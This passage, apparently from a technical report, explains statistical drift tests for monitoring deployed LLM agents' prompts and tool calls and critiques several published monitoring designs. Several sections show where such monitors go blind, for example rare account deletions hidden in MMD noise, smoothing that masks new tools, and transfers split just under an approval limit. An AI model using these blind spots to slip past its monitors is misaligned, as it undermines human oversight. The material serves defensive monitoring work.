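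Combining several bandwidths avoids the split. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, computes MMD with a collection of kernels and reports drift if any of the MMD values exceeds its threshold. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it makes all the thresholds stricter. Because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results, this correction can be milder than dividing 5% by the number of kernels.

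The software in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) uses ten bandwidths for its aggregated test. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) runs MMDAgg with two sets of 1,999 resamples, one to estimate each kernel's threshold and one to find the correction. Each kernel therefore needs about 4,000 resamples, compared with a few hundred for a basic permutation test.

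Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead combine the MMD estimates from different kernels into a single statistic. They weight the estimates by their variances and correlations so that two nearly identical kernels don't count twice. In their simulations, this test outperformed single-kernel tests with the median bandwidth across a range of changes and dimensions. A combined test seems the better default for a team that has a few hundred prompts and doesn't know at what scale drift will appear. A learned kernel makes more sense if prompts are plentiful.

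### One test per dimension

A team can also skip the kernel and test each coordinate of the embedding separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test plots, for each sample, the share of records at or below each value. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. In the example with the angry and delighted customers, half the current prompts but none of the reference prompts lie below −2, so the gap is 0.5. The KS test thus detects the change in spread that the linear kernel missed. Its p-value comes from a formula, so it doesn't require shuffling.

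An embedding with 768 coordinates requires 768 tests. At a threshold of 0.05 per test, about 38 would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests and reports drift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/768, or 0.000065. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% regardless of how the coordinates depend on each other, but the stricter threshold reduces the power to detect real drift. Shortening the vectors to 32 coordinates raises the threshold to 0.0016.

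*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that testing each coordinate separately misses any drift that affects only the correlations between coordinates. For example, one coordinate might represent topic and another tone. If refund requests used to be polite and parcel requests angry, and now the reverse is true, each coordinate still has the same distribution as before. None of the KS tests would detect the swap, but MMD with a Gaussian kernel can, because it compares whole vectors.

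### A classifier as a test

A classifier can serve as a two-sample test if a team trains it to tell reference records from current ones:

1. Label every record "reference" or "current".
2. Train the classifier on half the records.
3. Let it guess the labels of the other half.
4. Use a binomial test to check whether its accuracy is better than chance.

If nothing has changed, the labels are unrelated to the records, so the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 held-out records, half from each sample, it must classify at least 113 correctly (56.5%) for a p-value below 0.05. With 2,000 records, about 51.9% is enough.

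This test is closely related to MMD. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50% equals the MMD for a kernel built from its yes-or-no answers. They also note that accuracy gives confident answers and near-guesses equal weight, which makes the statistic noisier. Comparing the classifier's average scores in the two samples takes its confidence into account.

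According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, the drift that the test can detect depends on the kind of classifier. A linear classifier on the embeddings can only partly separate the angry and delighted customers from the milder ones, because the new prompts lie on both sides of the old ones. A more flexible classifier can separate them completely but needs more training records.

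The classifier has the practical advantage of ranking individual records, so after an alarm a reviewer can start with the prompts it most confidently assigns to the current window. In the Amazon example, Alibi Detect trains two small layers on top of a frozen language model. The p-values in its first two runs were 0.644 and 0.697 without drift, and 0.006 and 0.003 with drift. Both detectors raised an alarm in every drifted run, so the example can't show which has more power.

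### Experiments that compare the methods

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly*, on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. They altered the second sample by adding noise, rotating or shifting images, removing part of a class, or making adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They repeated each experiment over five random splits with a threshold of 0.05.

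The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected, by the number of images in the second sample:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD after compression by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
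| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The representation mattered at least as much as the test. The most successful representation was the output of an existing classifier built to recognize what an image shows. It reduces each image to a list of ten probabilities, leaving far fewer dimensions to test. The separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction, which surprised the researchers. Small changes were hard to detect with any method. With 1,000 images, the best KS method detected 84% of shifts that affected all the images, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

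The tests also detected a difference between the training and test sets in the original split of the digit data, which most users had assumed was random. The trained classifier identified the sixes as a source of the difference, because they lean slightly to the right in the training set. The difference was real, but it didn't harm recognition.

These results are old and provide little direct evidence about prompts. Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work. A support agent that already sorts requests by intent could imitate their best method by testing the sorter's probabilities for drift, but the methods might rank differently on prompts.

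The newer comparisons on text are weaker evidence. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) finds that KS tests and MMD both detected every level of drift in its experiments. When documents were represented by weighted word counts with reduced dimensions, MMD also gave false positives, with an average p-value of 0.00 when there was no drift. A valid permutation test gives p-values that average about 0.5 when nothing has changed, so the two samples were probably not exchangeable, although the paper treats the result as a disadvantage of MMD. Fitting the dimension reduction to only one of the samples, for instance, could cause this. The p-values from the KS tests averaged 0.05 on the same data, which is also suspiciously low.

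Evidently AI's comparison covers more methods. Its staff took comments from Wikipedia, news items and food reviews, embedded them with BERT and an older model called FastText, and gradually added texts of one class to the current sample. They compared:

- the Euclidean and cosine distances between the average embeddings
- a classifier trained to tell the samples apart
- the share of coordinates that had drifted
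- MMD

They recommend the classifier as the default, with an alarm when its ROC AUC exceeds a threshold such as 0.55. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random current text higher than a random reference text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of drifted coordinates came second, though it did not detect the drift in food reviews, where the two classes overlap most.

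Evidently AI sells monitoring and built all of these methods into its library. It says the comparison is not academic research and the lessons may not apply to other kinds of drift. Adding texts from one class changes the average embedding, which favours the simple distances. The comparison mostly plots scores against the amount of drift and doesn't estimate false-alarm rates or power, so it can't show which test is best for an agent's prompts.

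### Numbers and names in embeddings

An embedding can stay almost the same when a single important detail in a text changes. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice owns 20% in one answer and 5% in the other. A model passes if it places the correct answer closer to the question. Accuracy averaged 54% across 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and the best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8.

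Drift detection is easier than this task because it only requires a change in the numbers to move the vectors consistently. The embedding doesn't need to capture that 20% is more than 15%. MMD might therefore still detect a doubling of every refund amount despite near-chance accuracy on this task, but the movement may be tiny compared with the ordinary variation between messages.

The distance an embedding moves may also have little to do with the size of the change. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that the similarity between embedded numbers followed their written form more closely than their value in 19 of 24 models. $100 and $900 differ in only one digit, while $199 and $200 differ in all three. An agent that raised its refunds from $100 to $900 could therefore cause less measured drift than one that raised them from $199 to $200.

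Account names cause a similar problem. Suppose that an agent sends payment confirmations, each naming a different account, and an attacker diverts a tenth of the payments to a single account. A test on the embeddings could miss the change because the messages keep the same topic, tone and length, and the names already varied. Counting how often the most frequent account appears would reveal the diversion. A team should therefore extract amounts, names and other critical details into separate fields and test these alongside the embeddings, for example with a KS test on the amounts. Each added test counts towards the correction for multiple tests.

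### ProxyDrift: attributes instead of raw text

ProxyDrift, a monitoring system from Microsoft, describes each request by a fixed list of attributes instead of an embedding. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues built it because privacy rules barred them from reading users' requests (*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, 2026). It runs in a chat system that creates and edits documents in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users.

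After each session, a language model inside the protected environment labels 17 attributes, including intent, formality, urgency, subject and expected output format. The system measures four more directly, such as language and word count. Only the labels leave the protected environment. The system counts them daily, and the team can compare their shares with those in the test sets used to evaluate the product.

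For each attribute, ProxyDrift measures the difference between the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon distance. This compares each set with the average of the two, and ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 if they have no category in common. The system then calibrates this distance d by shuffling the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times:

score = 1 − d / (average distance after shuffling), or 0 if this is negative

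Suppose that 70% of users want a Word file, 20% an Excel file and 10% a PDF, while the test set has 60%, 25% and 15%. The distance is 0.092. The average distance over the six ways to assign 60%, 25% and 15% to the three formats is 0.360. The score is therefore 1 − 0.092/0.360, or 0.74.

This shuffling differs from a permutation test, which shuffles the records themselves, and it doesn't produce a p-value. The score measures the size of a difference, regardless of the number of records. It is 0.74 whether the shares come from 20 requests, where chance could easily explain the difference, or from a million, where it could not. A team that also wants a false-alarm rate needs a separate test on the labels.

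The overall score is a weighted average over the attributes. Experts set the weights by importance, so a change in intent counts more than a change in formality. The system lowers the weight of any attribute that largely repeats an earlier one, such as word count when character count is already included. Levit and colleagues call a score of at least two thirds good and a score below one third bad.

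The paper's headline score of about 0.9 describes how well an artificial test set matched real traffic. For requests to create Excel files, the researchers took the attribute shares from one week in April 2026, drew about 1,000 artificial sets of labels from these statistics, and compared them with the same week:

| Test set | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing set, collected by hand | 0.284 |
| Artificial set, each attribute drawn separately | 0.897 |
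| Artificial set, related attributes drawn together | 0.917 |

The artificial sets' high scores are unsurprising, since the sets were made from the shares that the score compares. The existing set's low score is more informative because it shows that the team had been evaluating its product on unrepresentative requests. This affected the results, as a language model grading the product's accuracy from 1 to 5 gave it 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on an artificial one. The evaluation doesn't include a known change in live traffic, so 0.9 is not a detection rate, and the paper doesn't establish how reliably ProxyDrift would detect drift from one week to the next.

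The method also depends on consistent labels. To check them, Levit and colleagues had a language model write requests from 450 sets of labels and then had the classifier label those requests. The average mismatch between the original and new labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after they merged categories that the classifier confused and rewrote unclear definitions. The classifier recovered common emotions well but often labeled rarer ones, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as neutral. A rise in uncertain users could therefore leave the recorded shares almost unchanged, as would any change that none of the 21 attributes describes.

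## Comparing tool choices in logged traffic

Unlike prompts, tool names don't need an embedding. Two calls either use the same tool or they don't, so the simplest kernel for tool names is

k(x, y) = 1 if x and y are calls to the same tool, and 0 otherwise

The features behind this kernel are a list with one entry per tool. For a given call, the entry for the called tool is 1 and all others are 0. Averaging these lists over a sample gives the share of calls that went to each tool. Since MMD is the distance between average features,

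MMD² = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the share of tool i in the reference distribution and qᵢ its current share. For the support agent, knowledge search fell from 50% to 40% and refunds rose from 5% to 15%, so MMD² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

The formula with three average similarities gives the same result. Here, the average similarity is the probability that two random calls use the same tool. That probability is 0.365 within the reference sample, 0.295 within the current window and 0.320 between them. The formula therefore gives 0.365 + 0.295 − 2 × 0.320 = 0.02. Wang and colleagues use the same kernel in AgentProv, but on fixed prompts instead of logged traffic.

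The kernel is characteristic, so MMD is zero only if every tool has the same share in both distributions. The kernel has no bandwidth, and computing MMD requires only one count per tool instead of a table of kernel values. However, the kernel gives every pair of different tools the same value. If a developer renames the refund tool, the change looks like one tool disappearing and another appearing, so the team should map old names to new ones before running the test.

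If nothing has changed, the biased estimate of MMD² from m reference calls and n current calls, all independent, averages

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) × (1/m + 1/n)

For the support agent, the chance level is about 0.013 with 100 calls in each sample and 0.0013 with 1,000. A value of 0.02 is therefore unremarkable with 100 calls but far above chance with 1,000.

### Four other measures

Monitoring software often compares shares with other measures, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to rare tools.

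The chi-squared statistic compares each count with the count we would expect if both samples had the same shares. The expected counts come from pooling the samples. For each tool in each sample, we square the difference between the observed and the expected count, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. If both samples contain n calls, this simplifies to

χ² = n × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (pᵢ + qᵢ)

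where pᵢ and qᵢ are now the sample shares. With 100 calls in each sample, knowledge search contributes 1.1 and refunds contribute 5.0, for a total of 6.1 and a p-value of 0.11. The same shares with 200 calls in each sample give 12.2 and a p-value of 0.007.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(current ‖ reference) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits per call needed to record the current calls with a code designed for the reference shares. In the running example it is 0.109 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.082 bits, so a team must state which direction it uses.

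The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

For the support agent it is 0.023 bits. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Levit and colleagues use in ProxyDrift.

The population stability index (PSI), a measure from credit scoring, adds the two directions of KL divergence, using natural logarithms:

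PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

It is 0.132 for the support agent. Users of PSI usually compare it with a fixed cutoff, which is unreliable in small samples.

Any of these measures can serve as the statistic in a permutation test. The choice of measure affects only the test's power, not the limit on its false-alarm rate.

### A rare but dangerous tool

Suppose that the support agent has a fifth tool, which deletes customer accounts. In a reference sample of 1,000 calls it accounts for one call (0.1%), and in a current window of 1,000 it accounts for ten (1%). Knowledge search falls from 49.9% to 49.0%, and the other shares stay the same. The two tools contribute as follows to each measure:

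| Measure | Account deletion | Knowledge search |
|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Chi-squared | 7.36 | 0.08 |
| KL (current ‖ reference), bits | 0.033 | −0.013 |
| Jensen–Shannon, bits | 0.0031 | 0.00003 |
| PSI | 0.0207 | 0.0002 |

MMD² depends only on each tool's change in percentage points, so a tenfold rise in account deletions counts the same as a slight dip of the same size in searches. Chi-squared, Jensen–Shannon and PSI give the change in deletions about 100 times as much weight as the change in searches. KL also emphasizes deletions, but the term for a single tool can be negative, so only the total is meaningful.

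The rise in deletions adds about 0.00016 to MMD², while chance alone would add 0.0013 on average. The unbiased estimate removes this average but still has a standard deviation of about 0.0012, roughly eight times the effect of the rise. A permutation test on MMD would almost never detect the rise.

A chi-squared test on all five tools isn't enough here either, because the statistic is 7.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The deletion tool accounts for nearly all of that statistic, but the test also has to allow for chance differences in the other four tools.

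An exact test on the deletion tool alone avoids this. If the tool's share of calls has not changed, each of the 11 deletion calls is equally likely to fall in either sample, as in 11 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 1 to 10, in either direction, is 24/2,048, or about 0.012. Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for the fixed sample sizes, gives nearly the same p-value.

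High-risk tools therefore need their own tests, but only a few should have them. With one overall test and three tests for single tools, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the rise in deletions still raises an alarm. With a fifth test, the threshold falls to 0.01 and the rise no longer raises an alarm. If a tool should never run without approval, a simple rule that flags every call is a better safeguard than a statistical test.

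Calls from the same conversation depend on each other, so the exact test should count conversations with at least one deletion rather than individual deletions.

Another option is to keep MMD but change the kernel. If two calls to tool i score wᵢ instead of 1, then

MMD² = Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If both samples have size n and each tool's weight is 1 divided by its pooled share, the chi-squared statistic is n/2 times this MMD². A team can instead weight each tool by the harm it could do, as long as it sets the weights before looking at the current window. Chance variation in the other tools can still hide a change in a heavily weighted one, so this doesn't fully replace a separate test for that tool.

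### Tools with a count of zero

A new tool has no calls in the reference sample, and a retired tool has none in the current window. MMD² needs no adjustment for either. If a tool goes from 0 to 10 calls out of 1,000, it adds 0.01² (0.0001) to MMD², 10 to chi-squared and 0.005 bits to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The usual chi-squared p-value becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, but a permutation test doesn't have this problem.

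KL divergence from the reference is infinite if the current window contains even one call to a tool that never appears in the reference. If a tool disappears instead, its term is zero, and the change affects the divergence only through the increased shares of other tools. PSI is infinite in both cases.

When a tool has no calls in one of the two samples being compared, programs that compute the population stability index (PSI) usually replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends on that number. For a tool that rises from 0% to 1% of calls, replacing the zero with 0.01% gives a PSI term of 0.046, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.092.

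RiskGate, a monitoring system that Marín and Chaudhary (2026) present in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, smooths the reference shares. In their example, 100 past operations consist of 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. The smoothed shares are 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%, which matches adding one to each count. Smoothing keeps KL finite, but it can also make a new tool harder to detect. Under the same rule, a fourth tool with no past calls would get a reference share of 1/104, or about 1%. If it then made up 1% of the current window, its term in the KL sum would be almost zero.

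A detector with a fixed list of tools can similarly miss calls to new ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detector that counts a run's calls to each tool that appeared in its training data. If a run uses only unknown tools, every count is zero, so the detector can't distinguish it from a run without any tool calls. Teams can avoid this by adding a category for unknown tools.

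### Call order

The support agent might normally search the knowledge base, look up the order and then issue a refund. If it starts issuing the refund before looking up the order, each tool still accounts for a third of the calls, so every measure above is zero.

The simplest remedy is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive calls within a task. For n = 2, half the pairs in the reference sample are "search, lookup" and half are "lookup, refund". In the current window, half are "search, refund" and half are "refund, lookup". Treating each pair as a category gives an MMD² of 4 × 0.5², or 1.

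Longer n-grams capture more of the order of tool calls but leave fewer observations of each n-gram. Four tools allow 16 different pairs, while 50 tools allow 2,500 pairs and 125,000 triples. Most of these will be rare or absent from the logs, which brings back the problems of rare tools and zero counts.

Edit distance compares two whole sequences by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Turning "search, lookup, refund" into "search, refund, lookup" takes two edits, for example deleting the lookup and adding it again at the end.

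To compare samples, a team can replace ordinary distance with edit distance in the energy distance formula. If every reference task follows the first sequence and every current task the second, the average distance is 2 between the samples and 0 within each, so the result is 4. A permutation test on this statistic keeps its false-alarm rate if it shuffles whole tasks. However, edit distance doesn't generally correspond to a kernel, so the statistic could be zero even when the distributions differ.

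### Argument values

A kernel can compare arguments as well as names. For example, two calls to different tools could score 0, while two calls to the same tool score the Gaussian similarity of their arguments. Suppose that the refund share stays at 5% but every refund rises from $50 to $100. With a bandwidth of $25, the similarity between an old and a new refund is 0.135, and

MMD² = 0.05² + 0.05² − 2 × 0.05² × 0.135 = 0.0043

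This MMD² is small for a doubling of every refund because the formula squares the tool's share. At a share of 0.1%, the same doubling would give an MMD² below 0.000002. Testing the refund amounts separately avoids this dilution. A KS test on only the refund calls would give a gap of 1, the largest possible, no matter how rarely the agent issues refunds.

For arguments with a few fixed values, such as a shipping method, any of the measures above works. Account numbers are harder because many appear only once, so KL divergence on the raw values would be infinite in almost every window. A team could instead record whether the agent has used the account before.

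Dabas and colleagues, who studied how memories of private habits distort arguments, compare runs parameter by parameter. They list the values each parameter took in five runs without the added memories, identify the security-critical parameters, and mark whether each later run deviated. This works because every run has the same task. In logged traffic the tasks differ, so a change in refund amounts could mean that customers are returning more expensive goods.

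### Calls per task

Tool shares don't show how many calls a task takes. If the agent starts making every call twice, its costs and delays may double while the shares stay the same. The number of calls per task therefore needs its own comparison, using a KS test or MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

Long tasks can also distort the shares. Suppose 100 tasks make four calls each, and the 400 calls match the reference shares. If the agent then gets stuck in one task and makes 200 more knowledge searches, the share of knowledge search rises from 50% to 67%. MMD² is 0.041, twice the value in the running example, even though 99 of the 100 tasks are unchanged.

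To see what the agent typically does, a team can compute each tool's share of calls within each task and then average the shares over the tasks. The stuck task then counts for only 1% of the result. The test on calls per task is more useful for detecting such loops, especially if the team also records the longest task.

Some features describe a run without naming any tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* uses ten of these, including run length, tool variety, the share of calls that appear to write data, and the length of tool results. Such features remain comparable when a team replaces or renames its tools, but they can't show that the agent has switched from one tool that writes data to a more dangerous one.

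### Published designs

There seems to be no published field study that applies MMD to a deployed agent's logged tool calls. AgentProv sends its own prompts, and ProxyDrift compares attributes of requests. Three designs from early 2026 monitor tool use with other statistics, but none has a measured detection rate for known changes in live traffic.

#### Agent Stability Index

Abhishek Rath's Agent Stability Index, from *Agent Drift* (January 2026), combines 12 measures. Three of them concern tools:

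- a chi-squared statistic for how often the agent calls each tool
- edit distance for the order of the calls
- KL divergence for the argument values of each tool

The other nine measures cover properties such as the similarity of outputs, agreement between agents and how often people intervene. Rath rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none, then takes a weighted average to get the index. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference sample, and each current window contains 50 interactions. The index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

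This threshold makes the index insensitive to changes in tool use. The three tool measures have a combined weight of 0.25, so if all three fell to 0 while the other nine remained perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. A complete change in tool frequencies alone would lower it only to 0.92. The reference sample is also small. With one call per interaction, a tool with a 5% share would appear about once in 20 interactions, with a 36% chance of not appearing at all.

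The paper's figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Although the limitations section refers to data from financial services applications, the methods section describes only simulations. The figures therefore depend on how Rath modelled drift and are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how well the index detects it.

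#### AgentAssay

AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj (2026) developed for testing agents before release, describes each run with 14 numbers. These include the frequency of each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. To compare two versions of an agent, it uses Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several features at once:

T² = mn/(m + n) × dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference between the two average feature vectors and S is their pooled covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary and correlate within each sample. Dividing by S gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Apart from the constant, T² is an MMD² with a linear kernel on rescaled features, so it misses any change that leaves all the averages the same.

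S cannot be inverted when the frequencies add up to 1, because the last frequency follows from the others. AgentAssay therefore first reduces the features with PCA, keeping enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. A tool with a 0.1% share contributes very little variance, so this step could remove a rise in account deletions before the test, unless the program rescales the features first.

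Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with real calls to five models, for a total of $227. The agents handled online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The tasks were short, with trials averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model. In the main comparison, T² with about 20 runs per check had a reported power of 0.86, while tests that only counted successes had a power of 0 because every run succeeded.

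The paper never states what change the test was meant to detect, so the figure of 0.86 is hard to interpret. If the runs came from an unchanged agent, it would be a false-alarm rate. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults could settle the question, but they were still being prepared. The text also gives the power as 0.79 in some places. Bhardwaj suggests applying the method continuously to production logs as future work.

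#### RiskGate

RiskGate monitors two streams, transaction outcomes and the tools an agent calls. For tool calls, it computes the KL divergence of the tool shares in the last 200 calls from the smoothed reference shares. To set the threshold, it simulates 5,000 windows from the reference shares and takes the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. Transactions have the same 0.5% limit, so the combined false-alarm rate should be at most 1%. If the divergence exceeds the threshold, RiskGate blocks the action.

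The simulation treats the reference shares as exact, although they are estimates from past calls, and this can make false alarms much more common than intended. With three tools and a reference sample no larger than the current window, a large-sample approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 7% for the tool stream instead of 0.5%. With ten times as many reference calls, the rate falls to about 0.8%. A permutation test avoids the problem because it accounts for chance variation in both samples.

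RiskGate also adjusts its thresholds based on feedback about earlier alarms, penalizing a false alarm twice as much as a missed anomaly. Once it changes a threshold from its simulated value, the 1% limit may no longer apply.

Marín and Chaudhary use a worked example to show a weakness of monitoring tool names. An attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit at which a second person must approve them. After four transfers, the KL divergence is about 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085, because transfers are a common operation. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. It looks for at least three transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together exceed it.

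The example uses assumed parameters, and the paper reports no measured detection or false-alarm rates. Marín and Chaudhary also claim that an agent can breach its limits within hundreds of operations, and they cite Rath's median of 73 interactions as part of the observed data behind that claim. Rath's figure comes from a simulation, so it doesn't independently support the claim.

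## Choosing and keeping a reference distribution

All the measures above compare the current window with a reference sample, so the result depends on both. Suppose the support agent now makes 15% of its calls to the refund tool. A test on 1,000 calls from each period will almost certainly detect drift if the reference sample comes from January, when the share was 5%, but probably not if it comes from last week, when the share was 14.5%. Neither result is wrong, because an alarm only means that current behaviour differs from the reference sample. If the agent was faulty when the team collected that sample, the difference may be an improvement.

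*The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that few researchers study which records a drift detector should compare, although this choice is one of the most important factors in detecting drift.

### Frozen, sliding and renewed references

There are three main designs:

- A frozen reference is a single sample, often from soon after release, that the team keeps for all later comparisons.
- A sliding reference covers the period just before the current window and moves forward with it.
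- A renewed reference stays fixed until the team approves a change to the agent. The team then replaces it with a sample of the new behaviour.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used a sliding reference on public test data and a frozen one on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol. They chose the frozen reference partly because it needed much less computation.

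*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* also lists growing references, which start at a fixed date and keep every record since then.

#### Slow change

The designs give very different results when an agent changes slowly. Suppose that the refund share rises from 5% to 15% by 0.5 percentage points a week for 20 weeks, while the share of knowledge search falls at the same rate. In the twentieth week, the comparisons are as follows:

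| Reference | Difference in refund share | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding (the week before) | 0.5 points | 0.00005 |
| Growing (all earlier weeks) | 5.25 points | 0.0055 |
| Frozen (the first week) | 10 points | 0.02 |

The difference from the frozen reference is 20 times the weekly difference, so its MMD², which squares the difference, is 400 times as large. With 1,000 calls a week, chance alone gives a biased MMD² estimate of about 0.0013, roughly 25 times the MMD² from one week's change.

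A test on the refund share alone does little better with a sliding reference. At a threshold of 0.05, it would raise an average of one alarm in 20 weekly comparisons for an unchanged agent and about 1.4 for the drifting agent. With the frozen reference, it has a 94% chance of raising an alarm in week eight, when the share has reached 9%.

A sliding reference also hides a sudden change soon after it happens. If a faulty release triples the refund share overnight, the test will probably detect drift that week. By the following week both samples contain the fault, so a team that overlooks the first alarm may not get another until someone fixes the fault, which changes the refund share again.

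Longer windows help detect slow change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) says small windows are better for sudden drift but may miss gradual change. In the example, comparing the last ten weeks with the ten before them gives a difference of 5 points, but the team must wait much longer for the result. *The Window Dilemma* cites work by Lazarescu and colleagues that keeps several reference windows of different sizes. Similarly, the support team could compare each week with the previous week, the week two months earlier and the first week, using a stricter threshold for each comparison.

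#### Ageing

The opposite problem is that a frozen reference becomes outdated. Suppose the shop adds a product line that customers return more often, and refunds settle at 8% of calls. Nothing is wrong, but a test against the old 5% would raise an alarm in about 78% of weeks at 1,000 calls a week, and in almost every week at 5,000.

People soon ignore an alarm that is always on. It also hides new faults. If an error later pushes refunds from 8% to 10%, the alarm doesn't change, because the test was already detecting drift. Plotting the size of the difference over time can still reveal the second change, but the p-value can barely fall because it is already near its minimum.

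The descriptions of an agent's tools can also change after the team has stored the reference. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) studies this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools that other organizations provide. It reconstructs 120 observations of the official MCP registry over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers, and finds that 3.3% of the description texts changed within 30 days. If an agent used 20 typical servers whose descriptions changed independently, the chance of at least one change in a month would be about 49%. The real chance depends on which servers the agent uses, because the changes are spread unevenly across servers. The study doesn't measure whether the tools themselves changed.

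Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with memory is no longer the same test subject a week later, even if nobody has declared a change. They suggest collecting new baselines while the agent is in service, setting conditions under which old evidence expires, and making someone responsible for both. A support team could give each reference distribution an owner and a review date.

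#### Renewal

Updating the reference after each approved change avoids constant alarms, as long as someone decides that the new behaviour is acceptable. If the program replaces the reference whenever it detects drift, it will raise one alarm for a fault and then treat the faulty behaviour as normal.

*Qualixar OS* (2026) presents software for running groups of agents that decides automatically when to reset a reference distribution. Language models called judges score the agents' work, and the software compares each judge's recent scores with a reference distribution. It suspends a judge that drifts alone. If at least half the judges drift at once, it resets their reference distributions using a separate evaluation set. If a provider's update made most of the judges too lenient, the reset might make their lenient scores the new standard.

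The rule will also rarely take effect. It requires a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.877, and the maximum is 1 when computed in bits. The running example, in which refunds tripled, gives only 0.023. If the software uses natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693, so the alarm can never go off.

Stability Monitor, a system that tests model services with fixed prompts, also renews its baseline.

Renewing the reference often can hide slow change, just as a sliding reference does. If the support team renewed its reference every four weeks during the 20-week rise, each renewal would build another 2 points of the rise into the reference. The team should keep its old references and compare each proposed one with the first, so that whoever approves it can see the total change.

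### Faults and gaps in the reference

A reference sample that contains faults makes them look normal. Suppose refund calls make up 5% of the reference sample, and three in five of them are mistakes. A test wouldn't flag the same mistakes in the current window, but it might raise an alarm when a developer fixed them and the share fell to 2%.

Sometimes only part of the reference is affected, because the change began while the team was collecting it. If a fraction c of the reference records come from the new behaviour and the rest from the old, the average features of the reference lie a fraction c of the way towards the new ones. Therefore

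MMD²(reference, current) = (1 − c)² × MMD²(old, new)

If half the reference is contaminated with drifted data, MMD² falls to a quarter of the value a clean reference would give. For the support agent, the refund share in the reference would be 10% instead of 5%, and MMD² would drop from 0.02 to 0.005.

A team can test the first half of the reference against the second half to find a change that began partway through. This won't reveal a fault that was present throughout, so people should also review a random sample of the records.

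The period just after a launch makes a poor reference because many of the first users may be staff or enthusiasts who try unusual requests, and the developers are probably still fixing faults. Collecting more records from the same period doesn't solve this. The team can use a provisional reference for the launch and replace it once the daily shares of different kinds of records have settled.

Rath's simulation in *Agent Drift* illustrates the danger of a short baseline. It compares each workflow, which is a single task, with its own first 20 interactions. Agents often gather information early in a task and act on it later. A report-writing agent, for example, might query a database at first and send emails at the end. Normal progress through a task could therefore look like drift when later interactions are compared with the first 20. The shortest simulated workflow had only 5 interactions,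 too few to complete the baseline.

### Cycles and context

Most agents' traffic follows a weekly pattern. Suppose refunds make up 11% of the support agent's calls on Mondays, after customers have opened their parcels at the weekend, and 4% on every other day. A daily test with a sliding reference would tend to raise an alarm each Monday, when the share rises, and another each Tuesday, when it falls back. A test with a frozen reference that covers whole weeks would still raise an alarm on Mondays, because it would compare 11% with an average of 5%, if all days are equally busy.

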